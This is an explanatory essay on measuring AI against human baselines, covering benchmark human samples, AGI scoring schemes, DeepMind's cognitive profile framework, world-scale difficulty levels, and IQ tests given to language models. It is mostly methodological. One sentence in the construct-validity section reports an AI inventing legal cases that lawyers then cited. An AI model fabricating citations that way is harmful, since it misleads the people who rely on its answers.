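Someone could truthfully call this system exceptional, average or very weak, depending on whom they compare it with. The right comparison group depends on the purpose. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers fill most jobs with specialists rather than randomly selected people. A system that beats 99 percent of adults at physics could still be a poor substitute for a physics lecturer.

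The conditions under which people take a test can also change how a machine compares with them. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, gave 153 people questions about images from ten benchmarks for vision-language models. People saw some images for only 80 milliseconds, generally too briefly to move their eyes, and others for as long as they liked. They read some questions before seeing the image and others only afterwards. They got 66.9 percent right when they saw the image briefly and read the question afterwards, and 81.0 percent when they read the question first and had unlimited time. Of 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the first score, but only 6 beat the second.

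Kang and colleagues recommend the generous condition as the standard because it is closest to how researchers test models, but it doesn't show the best that people can do. One of the ten benchmarks, V\*, consists of questions about small details in large photographs. Its makers reported a human accuracy of about 99 percent, but Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6 percent, where guessing would have scored 50. They saw the photographs at most 6.7 inches wide and couldn't zoom in. A model may therefore beat them on V\* only because it could see the photographs in more detail.

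Testers also have to decide which tools people may use. Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, argues that people should take tests with the tools they normally use, since almost nobody now writes without a spellchecker or access to Wikipedia. This makes sense if the aim is to predict how well someone will do a job. But if those tools include AI, the test compares the model with people who have AI help. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build AI agents. For its human baseline, two people attempted each task and could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as an assistant. The agent being tested also ran on Opus 4.8. On most tasks it did worse than the better of the two people, which suggests that people still add something to the model's work. The result provides little evidence about how the model compares with people working alone.

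### Faults in human baselines

In a 2025 position paper, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines that AI researchers use. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists the main faults the review found: samples were small or consisted of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answered different sets of questions, and baselines had no measure of uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites the same review for a fourth fault, that some reports describe a model's score as "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were.

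An average from a small sample is especially misleading when it is reported without a margin of error. Suppose ten people average 70 percent on a benchmark, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error is 15/√10 ≈ 4.7 points, and the 95 percent margin for a sample of ten is about 11 points either way. A model that scores 78 percent might therefore be better or worse than the average person. Testing more people reduces this margin, but it doesn't fix a badly chosen group. Testing ten thousand graduate students would give a precise average for graduate students, which might differ from the average for the general population.

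People and models can face different tests with the same name. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through behavioural experiments designed for people, took most of its 31 numerical baselines from earlier studies. No human participants completed its versions of the tasks. *CogArena* warns that changing how a task works can shift the score even if the behaviour is the same, and describes plans to collect new human data.

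The comparison also depends on how the human results are summarized. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with 24 experienced researchers at designing and interpreting experiments. At least two experts try each task, and the baseline is the best attempt. A system exactly as good as these experts would beat the better of two only one time in three, because all three would be equally likely to come first. With nine experts, it would win one time in ten. A system can therefore fall short of this kind of expert baseline on most tasks and still be as good as a typical expert.

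Many benchmarks have no human baseline. Kang and colleagues checked the papers behind 101 benchmarks that ask questions about images and found that 52 reported no human results. Another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. Only one paper mentioned a time limit. Without these details, readers can't tell how careful the studies were.

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts to write a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under the standard, developers who compare a model with people should describe who the people were, how they were recruited, how their test differed from the model's and how the testers got them to perform well. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. The standard covers only reporting, so a report could meet it with a poor baseline, but readers would be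 able to see that the baseline was poor.

### A total score: "A Definition of AGI"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to turn human tests into a single score for machines. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The score runs from 0 to 100 percent, with 10 points for each of ten abilities adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model.

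| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The table is more useful than the totals because it shows the differences between abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, so it could solve hard problems but could not remember a user's name the next day. The totals are also out of date, since Hendrycks and colleagues list scores on the project's website only for these two models, released in 2023 and 2025.

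Rule induction earns up to 4 of the 10 points for reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues use two private sets of Raven-type matrices, each in a visual and a verbal version, with 2 points for each format. They average a system's percentile on the two sets and convert it as follows:

- below the 50th percentile: 0 points
- from the 50th up to the 90th: 1 point
- the 90th or above: 2 points

On the IQ scale, the two thresholds are at 100 and about 119. A system that improves from 99 to 100 goes from no points to half the points, while one that improves from 100 to 118 gains none. Measurement error alone could move a system across a threshold. GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points for induction.

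It is also unclear who the "well-educated adult" is. Hendrycks and colleagues don't name the population behind their matrix percentiles. For science, a system can earn points with the top grade in American Advanced Placement exams, which puts it at roughly the 80th percentile or higher of the students who sit them. Other parts require a fixed score on an AI benchmark, such as 85 percent on a test of common sense. Scoring 100 percent would require doing well on all of these, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this describes a highly proficient person, not just anyone with a degree. They report no scores for people on the whole battery, so a typical graduate might score 90 or 65, and nobody can convert GPT-5's 57 percent into a percentile.

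In people, reasoning with matrices predicts performance on many other tests. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it may not do so in AI, so they weight all abilities equally. This choice is reasonable, but the total depends heavily on it. If memory storage counted for 30 percent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 44 percent. Leaving memory storage out would raise it to 63 percent. Hernández-Orallo objects more generally that human lists of abilities may group quite different skills together only because those skills are correlated in people.

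*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the points also lets strengths make up for failures. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on the tenth gets 90 percent, the same as one with 9 out of 10 on everything. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that a system with 90 percent and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would penalize weaknesses more, but it goes too far, because GPT-5's single zero would reduce its overall score to zero, the same as a system that could do nothing.

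*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that nobody has established this battery's measurement invariance between people and machines. The same doubt applies to every human test that researchers borrow for machines.

### A profile: DeepMind's cognitive framework

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of weights by not calculating a total score. Their framework, developed at Google DeepMind, covers ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these.

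Under their proposal, a large sample of people would do the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the profile would show what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The tasks would stay private to prevent contamination, and an independent party would check both the tasks and the results.

The norm group would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the United States). Burnell and colleagues chose this group because they want to predict how systems will do in real situations, which often require abilities that people develop fully only as adults and through schooling. According to Todd, an earlier DeepMind framework, *Levels of AGI*, instead compared systems with people skilled at the task. A system was "competent" if it matched the 50th percentile of skilled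 people and "expert" if it matched the 90th. The system in the physics example could therefore be at the 99th percentile under the new framework and fall far short of "competent" under the old one.

DeepMind's framework and Hendrycks and colleagues' also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, although they admit that this is a little like concluding that people become more intelligent when they get a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues regard external search and very long inputs as workarounds that hide a weak memory. A chatbot that looks up its notes from yesterday's conversation might therefore do well on memory in DeepMind's framework and badly in Hendrycks and colleagues'. DeepMind's approach is better for predicting what a product will do, while the other is better for finding out what the underlying model lacks.

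So far, the framework is a plan. Burnell and colleagues published profiles of three hypothetical systems but no real ones, and they say good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public DeepMind contest to build the missing tests.

The human samples would have to be large. If a system's true position is the 50th percentile, a comparison with 100 people could easily put it anywhere from the 40th to the 60th. Reducing the margin to two points either way would take about 2,400 people, each doing the tasks for the faculty being tested.

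The profiles are also easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median on one or more faculties shows "significant cognitive weaknesses", but most people would also be below the median on at least one. Suppose that people's scores on any two faculties correlate at 0.5, about the usual figure for human tests. Each score, measured from the median, is then the sum of two equally variable parts, one shared by all ten faculties and one specific to that faculty. A person is above the median on all ten only if the shared part, with its sign reversed, is smaller than every one of the ten specific parts. These eleven numbers all come from the same distribution, so the chance that the sign-reversed shared part is the smallest is 1 in 11. About 91 percent of people would therefore be below the median on at least one faculty, and a system above the median on all ten would have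 a profile that few people have.

### Difficulty on a world scale

Romero and colleagues attach the human comparison to each question instead of to a whole test. They define a question's level of difficulty as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and B is the base of the scale. With B = 10, a question that 10 percent of people could answer is at level 1, one that 1 percent could answer is at level 2, and so on. If p = 0.03, then L = −log₁₀(0.03) = 1.52. The paper also uses an older version of the formula that adds half a level, which gives 2.02 for the same question, so anyone who compares levels needs to check which version produced them.

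A question's level means the same thing in any benchmark, whereas a human baseline becomes useless once models outgrow its benchmark and a harder one replaces it. Language models can also assign levels to new questions without anyone testing more people. There are separate scales for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences.

But nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues therefore took success rates from five public sources and used language models to convert them into estimates for everyone alive. One question comes from PISA, an international test of fifteen-year-olds. It gives the formula n/P = 140, where n is a man's steps per minute and P is the length of his pace in metres, and asks how fast a man with a pace of 0.80 metres walks. He takes 140 × 0.80 = 112 steps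 a minute, so he covers 112 × 0.80 = 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. Only 19 percent of the students got this right. To convert that figure, the language model had to allow for age, schooling, forgetting and illness. An estimate of 10 percent would put the question at level 1.0, and an estimate of 5 percent at level 1.3.

To test the method, Romero and colleagues gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as one country or age group, and asked for the rate in the whole sample, which they already knew. The table compares the models' estimates with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the whole sample did as well as the subgroup:

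| Test | Average error, models | Average error, no adjustment | Correlation, models | Correlation, no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR (reasoning) | 3–4 points | 7 points | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| PISA (reading, mathematics, science) | 9–11 points | not given | 0.76–0.83 | not given |
| TIMSS (school mathematics and science) | 12–16 points | 13 points | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

The models were clearly useful on ICAR, but on TIMSS the unadjusted results predicted which questions were hard better than any of the models did. The test was also easier than the real task, because the subgroup was part of the sample the models had to estimate, while most of the world's people are in none of these samples.

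The TIMSS estimates were better for some countries than for others. In a group of mostly Western and English-speaking countries, they correlated at about 0.59 with the true rates. In another group, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02, so they were almost useless for telling hard questions from easy ones. Romero and colleagues see this as a sign that the method fails predictably as cultural distance grows. Even if they are right, the failure is a serious weakness in a scale that is supposed to represent the whole world.

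The logarithm magnifies errors in the estimated share for hard questions. When half the world can answer, an error of 3 percentage points moves the level only from 0.30 to between 0.28 and 0.33. If the true share is 3 percent, the same error could produce an estimate of 6 percent, which lowers the level from 1.52 to 1.22, or an estimate of zero, for which the level is undefined.

Romero and colleagues respond to the worry that the method is circular by pointing out that people can define a unit as the length of an average foot and then use it to measure feet. This is a fair answer about the unit, but someone first has to measure the feet, and here language models are estimating their lengths.

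The estimates revealed a problem with the original scales, which assumed a base of 10 throughout. The fitted base was about 32 for volume, which reflects how long a task takes a competent person, and only about 1.3 for spatial reasoning. A system at level 5 on both scales would therefore be exceptional in volume, where about one person in 33 million would succeed at that level, but ordinary in spatial reasoning, where just over a quarter of people would.

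The paper concentrates on setting the scales and gives little information about where particular models rank on them. Its main finding about current AI is that, compared with people, AI systems have a higher level of knowledge than of other abilities. The norm group is the world's population, which includes babies and people with dementia, so high ranks are easier to reach. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that a system may rank higher against this group than against a sample of healthy, educated adults.

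The three methods can give very different results for the same improvement. In the table, five imaginary systems solve matrix puzzles at different percentiles of a single comparison group. The world-scale figures are based on the assumption that the hardest puzzles a system at the 92nd percentile can solve are those that 8 percent of people can solve.

| System's percentile | Hendrycks and colleagues (points out of 2) | Burnell and colleagues (percentile) | Romero and colleagues (level, B = 10) |
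|---|---|---|---|
| 52nd | 1 | 52 | 0.32 |
| 88th | 1 | 88 | 0.92 |
| 92nd | 2 | 92 | 1.10 |
| 99th | 2 | 99 | 2.00 |
| 99.9th | 2 | 99.9 | 3.00 |

Percentiles are the easiest of these to interpret, and the point system loses the most information. Only the logarithmic scale leaves much room at the top, where there is the least human data.

### Above the best people

Testers can't use a human norm group to rank a system above the group's best members. If a system beat all 2,020 people in the WAIS-5 norm sample, a statistician could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 0.15 percent (3 ÷ 2,020) of the population would do better. In the United States, that could still be about 400,000 people. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

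Testing more people would raise the upper limit of Romero and colleagues' scale but not remove it. Even if everyone on Earth took the test, a question that one person in 8.3 billion could answer would be at level 9.9, and a question that nobody could answer would have no level. Hendrycks and colleagues' score reaches its maximum much sooner. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, where the hardest topics are undergraduate calculus and probability, along with competition problems for schoolchildren. A system that went on to transform mathematics would gain no more points there.

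Tests also run out of hard questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, so a much better model could gain at most two more points. Testers can write harder questions or measure something other than success, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* does by comparing the number of actions the model needed with a human baseline. They can also have systems compete directly. Chess programs have been better than any person for decades, and people still rank them by having them play one another, but these rankings no longer show how a program compares with people.

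AI can also be judged by whether it helps to solve problems that nobody has solved before. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics until a proof found with AI settled it in November 2026. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra helped to solve long-open mathematical problems. These results can be judged without a norm group, because a proof is correct or incorrect however many people could have found it. Contamination is also a much smaller worry than usual, because a model can't have memorised a published solution that didn't exist, though it may have learned useful ideas and partial results from its training data.

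How impressive a solution is depends on who had already tried the problem. Generations of leading mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof is strong evidence of capability beyond that of the best individual people, at least on this problem. An obscure question may have remained open only because few people had spent much time on it. The proof also compares the machine with a whole profession, whose members shared their results for more than 160 years. An IQ test compares one person with other individuals, and nobody can convert a comparison with a profession into the percentile such a test gives.

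The conditions under which a proof was found also matter. "Found with AI" could describe a model that worked alone or one that filled in the steps of an expert's plan, and a proof that took an enormous amount of computing is weaker evidence of what an ordinary user can expect. A proof also doesn't show that the same system can read a picture puzzle or remember yesterday's conversation, since its abilities may be as uneven as those of the models in Hendrycks and colleagues' table.

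A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. If a system has a 1 percent chance of solving each open problem and its developer tries 500 of them, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent. That success might be historic, but the system would probably still fail on another problem of the same kind. Outsiders could estimate the success rate if developers published the list of problems before starting work on them.

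## What an IQ score means when the test-taker is a machine

Anything that can answer the questions on an IQ test can be given a percentile, while there is no way to convert a proof into one. In 2003, a student's short program took a dozen IQ tests and scored close to the human average.

### A program with an IQ of 96

Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, describe a program of about 960 lines, written in Perl. It identifies each question's type by searching for keywords. If it finds "number" and "sequence", it checks whether the numbers follow one of a few familiar rules, such as multiplying by a constant or adding the two previous terms. For 3, 6, 12, 24 it answers 48. If a word puzzle asks for two letters that complete "ma", "fa" and "chara", the program tries possibilities from a word list until it reaches "de".

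The program could do very little else. Sanghi and Dowe discussed how a program might solve matrices, compare heights or follow directions, but had not written code for these tasks. For questions the program couldn't handle, they gave it the average score from guessing, so a question with five options earned a fifth of a point. They also retyped most questions in a form the program could read, because a small change of wording could make it fail.

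The program averaged 96.27 over 12 tests, with scores from 59 to 112.5. It averaged 105.5 on the eight tests by Hans Eysenck and 78 on the other four. The overall average therefore somewhat overstates the program's performance, but a program with a few number rules and a list of words still beat the average person on most of Eysenck's tests.

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to let computers take IQ tests, starting with IBM's Watson, which had just won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that a third-year undergraduate had already written a program that took IQ tests, in a quarter of a semester. They didn't think the program was intelligent, so they took its scores to show that IQ tests don't measure intelligence in machines.

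Psychologists could easily put together a test battery that the program would fail, but programmers could then extend the program, and the psychologists would need new questions. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare such a battery to a CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. It would separate people from the machines of the time, which is not the same as measuring intelligence.

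### Language models on intelligence batteries

Language models can attempt far more of an IQ test than the Perl program could. Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave ten of them parts of the WAIS-IV, the edition before the WAIS-5. Clinical psychologists marked the answers and used the norms for people aged 25 to 29. The tests of processing speed had no faithful equivalent for a chatbot, so no model received a full-scale IQ. These are five of the results:

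| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini Nano | 89 | 95 | not tested |

GPT-4o's working memory and perceptual reasoning scores are 92 points apart. If the two indexes correlate at 0.5 in people and follow a normal curve, fewer than one person in a billion would have a gap that large. Gemini Nano, the smallest model, got the top score for general knowledge but ranked at the 0.1st percentile for putting mixed letters and numbers in order.

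The test conditions explain part of this. Unlike people, the models still had the digits available while they answered, and the researchers acknowledge that adapting the test in this way gave them an advantage. The adaptation also caused some odd failures, such as models responding to an instruction to listen by saying they couldn't hear.

These results are now history. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, built a harder battery of 428 questions, the AIQ Benchmark, because several models had reached the top of the Wechsler scales. The longest digit strings in the Wechsler test have nine digits, while the new ones run to 1,600 items. The table shows accuracy on some of the tests for three generations of Google's Gemini models:

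| Test | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing strings of digits | 55.6% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Balancing scales, described in words | 61.5% | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Balancing scales, shown in pictures | 28.2% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Completing visual patterns | 35.6% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 55.1% | 63.3% | 79.6% |

The paper concludes that models' ability to organise what they see has remained largely stagnant. That describes the older models better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which improved by 16 points on missing parts and did as well with pictured scales as with described ones. But nobody can convert its scores into IQs, because the AIQ Benchmark is normed on models rather than people.

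*Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, June 2026) understates what current models can do, because the study it describes tested old ones. Two of them, GPT-4 and Bing Chat, came out in 2023. In that study, *Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models*, the computer scientist Sherif Abdelkarim and four colleagues gave 18 models a self-scoring IQ test from 1996 with 14 kinds of question. The best models reached an estimated IQ of about 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones. GPT-4 got 79 percent of the verbal questions right but 53 percent of the numerical ones.

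The averages also hide some complete failures. No model ever correctly counted the shapes hidden in an overlapping pattern, although a visual IQ of 103 sounds normal. No model scored above 20 percent on missing-number puzzles, even though number sequences were the Perl program's strongest category.

Most of the circulating IQ figures for newer models come from TrackingAI.org, a website that regularly tests them. It uses its own offline test and Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, which has 35 picture puzzles with six options each and gives people 25 minutes. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that o3 scored 136 on the Mensa puzzles and 116 on the offline test. About one person in 120 would score 136 or more, while one in seven would score at least 116. The Mensa puzzles are public, so contamination may explain some of the difference, or the offline test may be harder.

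Jaš (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, found that scores rose steeply on both kinds of test. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* later listed GPT-5.2 Pro at 147 on the Mensa puzzles, a score that about one person in 1,200 would reach. OpenAI has since replaced that model with the GPT-6 series.

### Construct validity

When a machine takes an IQ test, its score may not mean what it would for a person. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor works and reads 0, but this doesn't mean the robot has died, because the reading only has its usual meaning when it is connected to a heartbeat.

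Construct validity is the strength of the evidence that a test measures what it is meant to measure. For human IQ tests, the evidence comes from predictions that psychologists have checked, such as that high scorers will tend to do well at school and at work, and that people will get similar results on differently built batteries. If many such predictions hold, and would be unlikely to hold by coincidence, the test probably measures something like intelligence. None of these checks involved machines, so they don't show that the same questions measure intelligence in a machine.

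Sühr and colleagues favour a stricter definition, by the psychologist Denny Borsboom and others, under which a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores. An IQ test given to the Perl program falls well short of this, because the program's score depended on which types of question its programmers had coded. A few more lines of code for number matrices would have raised its IQ score without making it better at anything else.

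Low scores can be just as misleading. If a blind person failed a set of picture puzzles, a psychologist would not conclude that the person reasons poorly. The models' perceptual scores from 2024 require the same caution.

AI researchers often skip this step with their own tests too. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched more than 46,000 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models.

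| What the benchmark papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of something contested, such as "harmlessness". The 53.4 percent comes from a lenient count, because Bean and colleagues included papers that merely suggested their design captured what users want. The percentages are also approximate, since agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

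Bean and colleagues give an example of how a test that works for people can mislead about machines. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score therefore may not predict how well it handles awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, including defining precisely what is being measured, choosing representative questions and studying the errors. They also advise separately testing any extra skill that a task requires, such as following a strict answer format.

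### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a more exact way to ask whether a test works alike in two groups. They start with a simple model of a score:

x = t + kθ + e

- x is the score on one subtest.
- θ is the ability that the subtest is meant to measure, in standard deviations from the human average.
- t is the score to expect from someone of average ability, for whom θ = 0.
- k is the loading, the number of points that the score rises for each extra unit of ability.
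- e is everything else that affects the score, such as luck, and averages zero.

A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same θ have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. This requires the same t and k in both groups, and the same spread of e. If only k is the same, a tester can still compare differences within each group, but cannot safely compare a member of one group with a member of the other.

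Suppose that θ is reasoning ability and the subtest is digit span, which Wechsler examiners score on a scale with a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 3 and a maximum of 19. Among people, let t = 10 and k = 1.8. Now take a machine that stores text exactly, so that it always gets 19 however well it reasons:

| Test-taker | Reasoning ability (θ) | t | k | Expected digit-span score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
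| Average person | 0 | 10 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Person who reasons very well | 2 | 10 | 1.8 | 13.6 |
| Machine that reasons like an average person | 0 | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Machine that reasons very well | 2 | 19 | 0 | 19 |

The first machine scores nine points more than a person who reasons equally well. In people, a score of 19 is three standard deviations above the mean. The correlation between the subtest and reasoning is 1.8 ÷ 3 = 0.6, so the best estimate of reasoning for a person with that score is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of 127. The same calculation overestimates the machine's reasoning by 27 points. No correction to the formula would help, because with k = 0 the score contains no information about reasoning.

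The error carries over to the total. The WAIS-5 full-scale IQ uses seven subtests. If every pair of subtests correlates at 0.5 in people, the sum of the seven scores has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of about 15.9. A machine with perfect storage, instant copying and a built-in dictionary might score 19 on Digit Sequencing, Coding and Vocabulary and 10 on the other four. Its total would be 97, which gives an IQ of 100 + 15 × 27 ÷ 15.9 ≈ 125. It would score higher than about 95 percent of people despite being average at reasoning. If it couldn't see and scored 1 on the three picture tests, its total would be 70 and its IQ would be 100.

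Real models resemble the imaginary machine in some ways. Nine of the ten models in the 2024 Wechsler study got 19 for digit span, and scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every digit question in the AIQ Benchmark correctly. But weaker models can be better than people at repeating digits and worse at reversing them. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, text versions of 13 psychological tasks. The models repeated 75 percent of nine-digit strings correctly, compared with 33 percent for people. They reversed 61 percent of three-digit strings correctly, compared with 96 percent for people. The strings stayed visible, so these figures don't measure how much a model can hold in memory. We would normally assume that a person who can repeat nine digits can also reverse three.

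Invariance can also fail question by question. The AIQ Benchmark's vocabulary test is meant to get harder by moving to rarer words, which people find harder to define, but its questions were about equally easy for the models throughout. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) is one of several attempts to try out new exam questions on models instead of people. Its review of earlier work found that much of the human order of difficulty also holds for models, though how much varies widely between subjects and tests. Where the order differs, a person and a model with the same total score will have answered different questions correctly.

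Sühr and colleagues estimated loadings directly, using a personality questionnaire. One statement, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is meant to measure open-mindedness. Its loading was 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 in GPT-4's answers, so open-mindedness explained 36 percent of the variation in people's responses and about 6 percent of the variation in GPT-4's. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human figure comes from 470 different people and GPT-4's comes from asking one model the same questions 100 times. Differences between runs of one model are mostly random, so a low loading would be likely even if different models varied in the way people do.

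Earlier work that Contreras reviews provides better evidence. In it, three models tended to agree with statements regardless of content, which shifted their answers by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. In the formula, this means the models had a different t.

A proper study of reasoning tests would need a large and varied sample of models, and it is unclear what would count as one. Many of the thousands of models on public lists are adaptations of a few originals. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo think the idea of an average machine is ridiculous, since someone can write a program that gets easy questions wrong and hard ones right.

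### Should AI take human tests at all?

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop giving human tests to AI and develop tests for it instead, partly because they worry about misplaced trust. Language models have passed the American bar exam, and a judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI had made up. Nothing suggests that exam results had swayed these lawyers, but the example shows that an exam can miss an AI's tendency to invent cases. Examiners don't check for this because people who know enough law to pass rarely do it.

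They also argue that some apparently human results are almost impossible to avoid. Personality questionnaires often pair opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverse the score for one of them. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets 4 for the first and 2 for the second. Its average of 3 is close to the human average even though its answers didn't depend on the questions, so a human-like score provides little support for the claim that a model has a personality.

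Defenders of human tests can reply that the scores remain useful if testers keep each ability separate and check it against other tasks. CogBattery, for example, includes a version of the Stroop task in which the test-taker must name a colour label and ignore a conflicting colour word. The conflict lowered people's accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, and the models' from 93 to 56 percent. An average over all the questions would have hidden this weakness, and without the human figures nobody would know that it was unusual. Among the nine largest models that answered without a reasoning step, the difference from people was small enough to be due to chance.

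Tests don't always measure in a model the ability they are named for. If models had a working memory like the human one, a model's scores on two working-memory tasks should help to predict its score on a third, beyond what its general level predicts. Hou and colleagues sorted 13 tasks into five groups of this kind and found no reliable improvement in prediction. About 15 percent of random groupings did at least as well. In simulations with groups about as distinct as those in people, the real grouping nearly always stood out from random ones, so the method should have detected a structure of that strength. The models were all open-weight, so the result may not apply to the best current systems, and no people took the text versions of the tasks. Still, the result is a good reason to report only that a model can reverse digits, and not to credit it with "working memory" unless its scores on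 other tasks support that.

On the balancing-scale problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro did more than twice as well when the scales were described in words, so its score depended heavily on the format. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38 of 39 right in both formats, which makes it much more likely that its score reflects an ability to solve the underlying equations, at least for problems of this kind.

Tests designed for AI need the same checks. Hernández-Orallo helped devise the C-test, which bases the difficulty of its sequence puzzles on Kolmogorov complexity instead of human results, and the Perl program scored slightly better than people on that too. Contreras wrote a questionnaire for chatbots, and their answers barely matched their behaviour. MMLU, a benchmark for language models, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Sühr and colleagues point out that training a model on law could therefore raise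 its average considerably, and that it would be absurd to say its general intelligence had increased.

Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on human tests can offer valuable insights into what models can do, but they object to treating the score as a measure of a human trait. That objection is right about IQ totals, which add up subtests that may measure different things in a machine. It is a weak reason to abandon the subtests themselves, which often have better human data than any test written for AI.

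### Inferences that survive

Someone who reads that o3 has an IQ of 136 can draw some of the conclusions that would follow for a person:

| Conclusion from a score of 136 | For a person | For a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Solved most of these puzzles | Yes | Yes |
| Beats about 99 percent of the norm group on these puzzles | Yes | Yes, if the conditions were comparable |
| Would do about as well on new puzzles of the same kind | Probably | Only if new puzzles confirm it |
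| Reasons well in general | Probably | Only if other reasoning tasks confirm it |
| Can do easier things, such as count overlapping shapes | Almost certainly | No |
| Will probably do well in a demanding job | More likely than average | No, without tests of the work itself |

Scores are more useful for comparing two versions of a model. If both take the same test in the same harness and neither has seen the questions, a clearly higher score shows that the newer version is better at that kind of question. This comparison doesn't depend on human norms or on whether the test measures intelligence.

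A low score on a subtest is a practical warning. In 2024, GPT-4o's perceptual score of 58 was a good reason not to rely on the model to interpret a diagram. But such a warning goes out of date faster for a machine than for an adult, whose scores usually change slowly. Gemini went from 28 to 97 percent on the pictured scales in a few generations, so a user who still relied on the old result would avoid a task that the new model does well.

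## Intelligence as efficient learning: the ARC-AGI tests

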